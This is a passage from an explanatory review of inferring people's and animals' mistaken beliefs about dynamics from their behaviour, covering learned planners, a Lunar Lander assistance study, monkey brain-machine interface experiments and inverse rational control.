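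An and colleagues applied their method to American survey data on whether married women had paid work, dividing household income into low, medium and high. The estimated beliefs differed clearly from how incomes changed in the data. Low-income households were too optimistic about moving up, and high-income households misjudged the risk of moving down. In simulations, accurate beliefs made women in low- and medium-income households more likely to work, and women in high-income households less likely.

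These estimates rely heavily on the assumption that preferences stay fixed. If the women's attitudes to paid work changed as they grew older, the resulting change in their choices would have to be attributed to their beliefs about income. In tests on simulated data that met its assumptions, the method performed well with moderately sized samples, including when the simulated people's beliefs were accurate. When their beliefs were false, assuming rational expectations gave wrong estimates of their preferences, and more data didn't correct them.

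### Learning the whole planner

All these methods assume that the demonstrator plans well and can be wrong only about the dynamics. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) assume less in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*. They train a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planner, including any biases. In simulated gridworlds, these biases included short-sightedness, inconsistent discounting, and overconfidence about whether moves would succeed, which amounts to a false belief about the dynamics.

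In one version of their method, the network learns from tasks with known rewards to predict the demonstrator's behaviour given the reward. The researchers then hold the network fixed and search for the reward that makes it reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour on a new task. This is the two-step method with a much more flexible first step.

The version without known rewards needs a different starting point, so the researchers first train the network to imitate an optimal planner. They then adjust the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations. The result depends on the demonstrator being close to optimal. In the panel example, a network that started with the real wiring could explain every press even if only the rewards were adjusted.

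Learning the planner could give better inferred rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But a neural network plans less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the resulting loss was much larger than the gain. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable future, observers will need a compromise between learning a demonstrator's biases from data and assuming specific ones. The soft-optimal model with unknown dynamics is one such compromise, because it assumes how the person plans and learns only their beliefs about the dynamics.

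## Does the approach work on people and animals?

Most of the demonstrators with false beliefs so far have been computer programs, whose beliefs researchers could look up, which they can't do with a person or an animal. Reddy and colleagues tried their method on 12 people and found that the fitted model made a hard game much easier to play. Their study gives weaker evidence that the model described what the players believed, and it did not test whether the model helps an observer infer what people want. Experiments with monkeys give better evidence about beliefs, but the strongest of them needed brain recordings as well as behaviour.

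### Twelve people and a lunar lander

In the game Lunar Lander, the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The craft has a main engine and two side thrusters, and the player chooses among six actions. The landing site can be in any of nine places, which gives nine tasks with the same physics but different rewards. Each reward includes a large bonus for landing between the flags, a large penalty for crashing or leaving the screen, and smaller penalties for speed, tilt and moving away from the site.

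Nine men and three women, with an average age of 24, read the rules and practised for 9 to 18 episodes. Each then played 45 episodes unassisted and 45 with a computer's assistance. The unassisted episodes supplied five demonstrations per task from each player.

Seven settings, including engine power and game speed, govern the physics. Game speed is how much time passes in each step of the simulation, and a shorter step gives weaker forces and slower motion. Reddy and colleagues used inverse soft Q-learning to find which mixture of their 100 random combinations of settings best explained the players' actions. Game speed mattered far more than the other six settings, so they also searched over speed alone, keeping the others at their normal values. The best-fitting game was slower than the real one, which matched their impression that players behaved as though they underestimated gravity.

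Some players had the assisted episodes first, before the researchers had seen them play unassisted, so each player's assistance used a model fitted to the unassisted play of all earlier players. The researchers then fitted a model to that player's own demonstrations and checked that it was the same as the one used for assistance.

### Acting on what the player expected

As in the earlier grid experiment, the computer uses the fitted model to look up where the player expects a key press to lead, and does not need to know the player's goal. It then executes the real action that comes closest to that outcome:

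executed action = the action a that minimises KL( T_int(·|s,a_player) ‖ T_real(·|s,a) )

The KL divergence measures how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. Here it is the sum over next states s′ of T_int(s′) × log[T_int(s′)/T_real(s′)], where T_int is the fitted internal dynamics. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. At the panel with crossed wires, someone who presses button 1 expects to reach state 2, so the computer would press button 0 for them.

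The rule copies the outcome the player expects, even when the player would prefer a different one. Suppose a player expects a press to reach a certain place 80% of the time, and that one real action gets there 70% of the time and another 95%. The divergences are about 0.026 and 0.140, so the computer picks the 70% action, although the player might have preferred the 95% one.

In Lunar Lander, every real action has one certain outcome, so the divergence is infinite unless the model predicts exactly that outcome. To keep the divergence finite, we can add the same small amount of Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to every outcome. The rule then picks the action whose real outcome is closest to the average outcome the model predicts.

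Assistance raised the success rate (F(1,11) = 109.58) and lowered the crash rate (F(1,11) = 126.33), with p below 0.0001 for both. With 12 players, these F values mean that the average improvement was about three times its standard deviation across players, so nearly everyone must have benefited. The craft flew 30% more slowly on average, and players went from 18 actions a minute to 84. They also rated the game on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

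| Statement | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I improved over time | 3.08 | 5.83 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| I understood how to complete the task | 6.42 | 6.75 |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one for "my actions were carried out". Without help, players felt that the game registered their key presses fairly well but rarely did what they meant. We would expect this from people with false beliefs about the controls, but also from people who pressed the right key too late.

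### Did the players believe in a slower game?

A slower版本 of the game explained the players' actions better than the real game did, but this alone is weak evidence that they believed the game was slower. A model with an adjustable speed will nearly always fit at least slightly better than one with a fixed speed. The agreement between fits to different players is stronger evidence, though something else the players had in common could also explain it.

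Slow reactions are an obvious possible explanation for the crashes, which Reddy and colleagues attribute partly to the game's fast pace. A conference reviewer asked whether real-time constraints alone could cause the errors in their grid experiment.

A slow reaction can look very much like a mistaken belief about gravity. Suppose a craft is falling at 6 metres per second, gravity adds 2 metres per second every second, and the engine pushes upwards at 5. With the engine on, the craft loses 3 metres per second every second, so it needs 6 metres to stop. A player who knows this intends to fire at a height of 6 metres but reacts 0.16 seconds late. By then the craft is at 5 metres and falling at 6.3 metres per second. That would be the right moment to fire if gravity were half as strong, so an observer who ignores reaction time will conclude that the player believes gravity is 1 instead of 2.

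Players' random errors can also make the fitted game slower than the real one, because the soft-optimal model used here has a fixed noise scale. If each step of the slow game changes the craft's motion half as much, a single press makes roughly half as much difference to what happens next. A log-ratio of 1 between the probabilities of choosing two thrusters would fall to about 0.5, and the predicted chance of choosing the better one would fall from 73% to 62%. A slow game could therefore fit erratic players better, even if they knew the real speed.

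The assistance could have worked even if the players had no false beliefs. A slow model predicts that the craft's motion will change only a little in each step, whatever the player presses, so the computer tends to choose real actions that keep the motion steady. Steadier flight would help a player with slow reactions as well as one with false beliefs. A useful control would assist people with models of several speeds, including some that fit their play badly. If the badly fitting models helped just as much, the fitted beliefs could not be the reason for the improvement.

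### No test of inferred goals

In the game, the computer inferred only the player's desired next state. The only test of reward inference used the simulated user on the grid. A reviewer suggested also testing it in Lunar Lander with a slightly different objective, such as hovering. The observer would fit a model of a player's beliefs on the landing tasks, watch the same player hover, and check whether inverse reinforcement learning with that model assigned the highest rewards to hovering. The published paper does not include this experiment.

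Another reviewer thought the method was more likely to be useful for correcting a user's commands, for example when they operate a robot remotely, than for inferring rewards. Reward inference requires somebody whose goal is unknown, who is willing to demonstrate several other tasks, and whose beliefs about the dynamics are badly wrong.

### A cursor driven by brain activity

Brain-machine interfaces allow a more direct comparison between real and internal dynamics. They turn recorded brain activity into cursor movements through a mapping the researchers choose, so the researchers know the real dynamics exactly. Golub, Chase and Yu (2013), in *Learning an Internal Dynamics Model from Control Demonstration*, used one to study a monkey whose goals they knew. They estimated its internal model together with the delay in its visual feedback. The internal model differed from the real mapping and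 explained the recorded brain signals significantly better.

Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, extended this work to two monkeys. An array of 96 electrodes in each monkey's motor cortex picked up about 26 usable units (single neurons or small groups) in one animal and 39 in the other. A target appeared in one of 16 places around the screen, and the monkey earned water by moving the cursor to it and holding it there briefly. The cursor followed the rule

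x_t = A x_{t−1} + B u_t + b,

where x_t is its position and velocity and u_t is the brain activity. The internal model has the same form, with the monkey's own versions of A, B and b.

The 16 targets serve as the tasks with known rewards, although the researchers did not write down a reward function. They assumed that the monkey always aims straight at the target from where it believes the cursor is. The monkey has to estimate the cursor's position because what it sees is 100 to 133 milliseconds out of date. The fitting procedure searches for the internal model under which the recorded activity would have sent the cursor most directly towards the targets.

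On trials left out of the fit, aiming errors calculated with the internal model were about 65% smaller than the cursor's real errors (70% in one monkey and 59% in the other). The monkeys succeeded on nearly 100% of trials, but the cursor sometimes took a roundabout route. Even then, their neural activity would usually have moved the cursor in the right direction if the cursor had worked as the internal model described.

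Golub and colleagues tested a version of the objection that the fitted model is merely a better way to read the monkey's aim. The researchers had calibrated the real mapping on only about 40 to 50 trials, so a model fitted to more data might do better even if the animal understood the cursor perfectly. They simulated monkeys that produced the right activity for the real mapping, then added noise that matched the recordings. The simulated activity looked worse through the fitted internal model than through the real mapping, the opposite of what they found in the real data.

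The fit assumed a direction of aim but no particular speed, so speed provided an independent check on the model. According to the fitted model, the monkeys were trying to hold the cursor steadier before a movement, and to move it faster during one, than the real mapping allowed.

A reviewer of the paper by Golub and colleagues asked whether the monkeys might understand the mapping but find some patterns of brain activity harder to produce. The researchers answered that the monkeys could drive the cursor in every direction, with gaps of less than a quarter of a degree between the directions they produced. This rules out a complete inability to move the cursor in some direction, but it is less clear whether it rules out a preference for patterns that are easier to produce.

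The same research group used the method again in *Constraints on neural redundancy* (2018) to work out which changes in brain activity a monkey would expect to have no effect on the cursor. They did this because a monkey's idea of how its brain activity moves the cursor can differ from the real mapping even when it controls the cursor well.

### Why the cursor's movements were not enough

Golub and colleagues' method stopped working when they replaced the brain activity with the cursor's velocity. The fitted models' errors were then about as large as the cursor's own, or larger.

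Suppose two neurons, with firing rates u₁ and u₂, move a cursor along a line. The real mapping moves it by u₁ + u₂, but the monkey acts as if it moved by 1.5u₁ + 0.5u₂.

| Activity (u₁, u₂) | Real movement | Movement the monkey expects |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 4 | 5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (1, 3) | 4 | 3 |

Someone who watches only the cursor sees the same movement three times. The recordings show that the monkey intended something different each time, and knowing the target then helps determine the numbers 1.5 and 0.5. When velocity is the sole input, the model can only rotate and stretch every movement in the same way.

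A record of key presses falls between these two cases. It contains the demonstrator's actual commands, but each command is one of a few keys instead of a list of 26 or more firing rates. The success with monkeys is therefore good evidence that animals act on mistaken internal models, but weaker evidence that an observer could recover such models from a person's key presses.

### Foraging for food and catching fireflies

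Demonstrators often can't see everything that matters. A foraging animal, for example, has beliefs about how quickly food returns to a place and whether there is food there now. *Inverse rational control* estimates both beliefs from behaviour, along with the animal's rewards and costs. It assumes that the animal updates its beliefs and chooses its actions rationally, given its possibly mistaken idea of how the world works.

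Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, tested the approach on a simulated animal that moves between two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random in each box, and a coloured light gives an unreliable hint about whether any is there. The animal can wait, travel, or press a button to open a box. The reward for food is fixed at 1 and serves as the unit for everything else. These were the beliefs of the simulated animal:

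| Chance per time step | Box 1, real | Box 1, believed | Box 2, real | Box 2, believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food appears in an empty box | 15% | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Food disappears from a full box | 5% | 10% | 4% | 8% |

The animal therefore expected food to return to the first box after 5 steps on average, but the real average was 6.7. It was also wrong about how informative the lights were. It received a penalty of 0.3 for each press and 0.2 for each step of travel, and a reward of 0.2 for resting in the middle. The algorithm estimated the animal's beliefs, the penalties and the randomness of its choices from 5,000 time steps of behaviour. The estimates were close to the true values, and a second simulated animal that used them behaved much like the first.

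Beliefs and unknown rewards can trade off exactly, as shown earlier. Wu and colleagues limit this problem by assuming that they know the structure of the task, which leaves only about ten unknown numbers, but some of the trade-off remains. They note that a higher cost of pressing the button offset the animal's expectation of more food, so it did not press more often. (The disappearance rates the animal believed in are twice the real ones in the paper's text, but lower than the real ones in a figure caption.) Similar behaviour by the second animal is also weak evidence that the estimates are right, because different combinations of beliefs and costs can produce similar behaviour.

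Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, extended the method to steering, where positions and actions vary continuously and the observer cannot see the animal's sensory noise. They trained a single neural network that takes beliefs and rewards as an extra input and acts well under any combination of them, so that they did not have to solve the planning problem again for each guess about the animal's beliefs and rewards. The observer then searches for the combination that makes the recorded actions most likely. This worked on simulated animals, as did the foraging method in *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020), which also relates the inferred beliefs to brain activity.

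The steering task imitates an experiment in which monkeys "catch fireflies". A target flashes on a virtual ground for 0.3 seconds, and the monkey uses a joystick to travel to where it was. *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies* (Chen, 2022) describes the first use of inverse rational control on real data, which came from monkeys doing this task. The fitted quantities include the noise the animal assumes in its own observations and the relative value it places on rewards and actions.

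The firefly task shows how hard it is to separate these quantities. *Coding of latent variables in sensory, parietal, and frontal cortices* reports one example session, with targets 1 to 4 metres away, in which the distance a monkey travelled rose by about 0.9 metres for each extra metre to the target. A monkey would stop short like this if it thought the joystick moved it faster than it does, or if it found travelling tiresome. Even a monkey with accurate beliefs might do it if it was unsure how far away the target was, because it should then shift its estimate towards the typical distance.

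Changing what the monkey can see may help distinguish a false belief about the joystick from a dislike of travelling. *Context-invariant beliefs are supported by dynamic reconfiguration of single unit functional connectivity* (2024) describes a version of the task with 50 times fewer of the ground markings that show the monkey its own motion, so the monkey has to rely much more on what it has learned about the joystick. A false belief about the joystick should cause larger errors in this version, while a dislike of travelling should have about the same effect in both.

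Foraging experiments also suggest that animals use internal models. In *Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques* (2024), unrestrained monkeys appeared to understand that waiting longer made a reward more likely. A compressed summary of their brain activity predicted their next choice better than the true state of the task did. This supports the idea that the monkeys act on their own model of the task's dynamics, but it doesn't show which probabilities that model contains.

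### When the demonstrator has a different goal

All these methods depend on an assumption about what the demonstrator wants, but a person may not adopt the reward a researcher prescribes. At the two-button panel, someone who is certain what the buttons do but cares only half as much about state 2 as the researcher intended behaves just like someone who thinks button 1 works half the time.

Lunar Lander has a similar weakness. The assumed reward penalises speed at every step, but a player who has read the rules may care only about landing, and so let the craft go fast. An observer who thinks the player dislikes speed can explain this by supposing that the player expects the craft to move slowly, and the fitted model does predict slow movement.

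Researchers can reply by testing the assumed goal separately. In *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys* (2024), researchers told people to pursue one of two objectives and used simulations to find behavioural signs that would distinguish the objectives. These signs revealed which objective each person had used, and the researchers then looked for them in monkeys, which they could not instruct. A similar check in Lunar Lander could show whether players respond to the speed penalty at all.

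The other option is to estimate the rewards too, as inverse rational control does. This protects against assuming the wrong goal, but once again, different combinations of beliefs and rewards can explain the same behaviour.

### When beliefs change with practice

In 36 sessions with one monkey, Golub and colleagues changed the cursor mapping partway through, so that some or all of the recorded units pushed the cursor in new directions. They re-estimated the monkey's internal model from a moving window of 48 trials. The estimate shifted towards the new mapping over several hundred trials, and shifted back when they restored the old one. A single model fitted to a whole session would have described a belief that the monkey never held during that session.

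Before the change, though, the monkey's internal model was wrong and stayed nearly the same over roughly 170 trials. The researchers suggest that the monkey was already doing well enough to have little reason to improve. This stability supports treating a practised demonstrator's beliefs as fixed, even when they are false. Lunar Lander players had good reason to improve, but on average they disagreed that they had improved without help. This gives some support to the same assumption, although the players were reporting only their own impressions.

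The order of the episodes could also have affected players' beliefs. Some players had just played 45 assisted episodes, in which the craft moved more slowly, and might still have expected it to move slowly in the unassisted episodes used for fitting. The order probably made little difference, since the model fitted to each player matched the shared model.

A moving window is reasonable when data are plentiful. In Golub and colleagues' experiment, 48 trials produced up to about 1,400 snapshots of activity, each with about 26 firing rates. Tracking a person's changing beliefs through key presses would be much harder. Brain recordings might also show a change before any new movement does. *Frontal and parietal planning signals encode adapted motor commands* (2025) looks for adapted commands in two monkeys while they wait to move, before they can see the result.

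### Separating false beliefs from limited planning

A person can know exactly what each action does and still plan badly, for instance by using a cruder model to save effort. This possibility hardly affects predictions of the person's next press, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to correct the person's beliefs, because those beliefs may already be accurate.

Suppose the craft from the earlier example is falling at 12 metres per second. It needs 24 metres to stop, but a player who looks only one second ahead doesn't foresee a crash until the ground is 13 metres away. Waiting that long would be a mistake even without gravity, so an observer would have to conclude that the player overestimates the engine's power.

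Three simple tests would help separate the explanations. Researchers could pause the game before each choice to remove time pressure. They could ask players to mark where they think the craft will be shortly after one press. They could give players a new goal, such as hovering, and see whether the beliefs fitted to landings predict what they do. The table gives the results we would expect.

| Source of the errors | Game paused before each choice | Marking where one press leads | Hovering |
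|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in weak gravity | Errors remain | Marks too high | Sinks below the chosen height |
| Slow reactions | Errors mostly disappear | Accurate | Swings above and below it |
| Looking one second ahead | Errors remain | Accurate | Few errors |
| Not minding speed | Errors remain | Accurate | Few errors |

The last two explanations predict the same results, so the researcher would need another test to distinguish them, such as paying players for gentle landings. Players who don't mind speed should then slow down, while those who look only a second ahead should still brake too late.

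Direct questions work best when the possible misconceptions are few and easy to put into words. In work on educational games that Reddy and colleagues cite, Rafferty and others infer a student's false beliefs from a fixed list of candidates and use them to choose hints. A teacher could check such an inference with one question. Questions are less reliable for skills like steering, because people may not act on knowledge they can put into words. If a player's marks are accurate but the fitted false belief still predicts how they hover, the observer has probably found the model they steer by, and telling the player the correct physics may not help.
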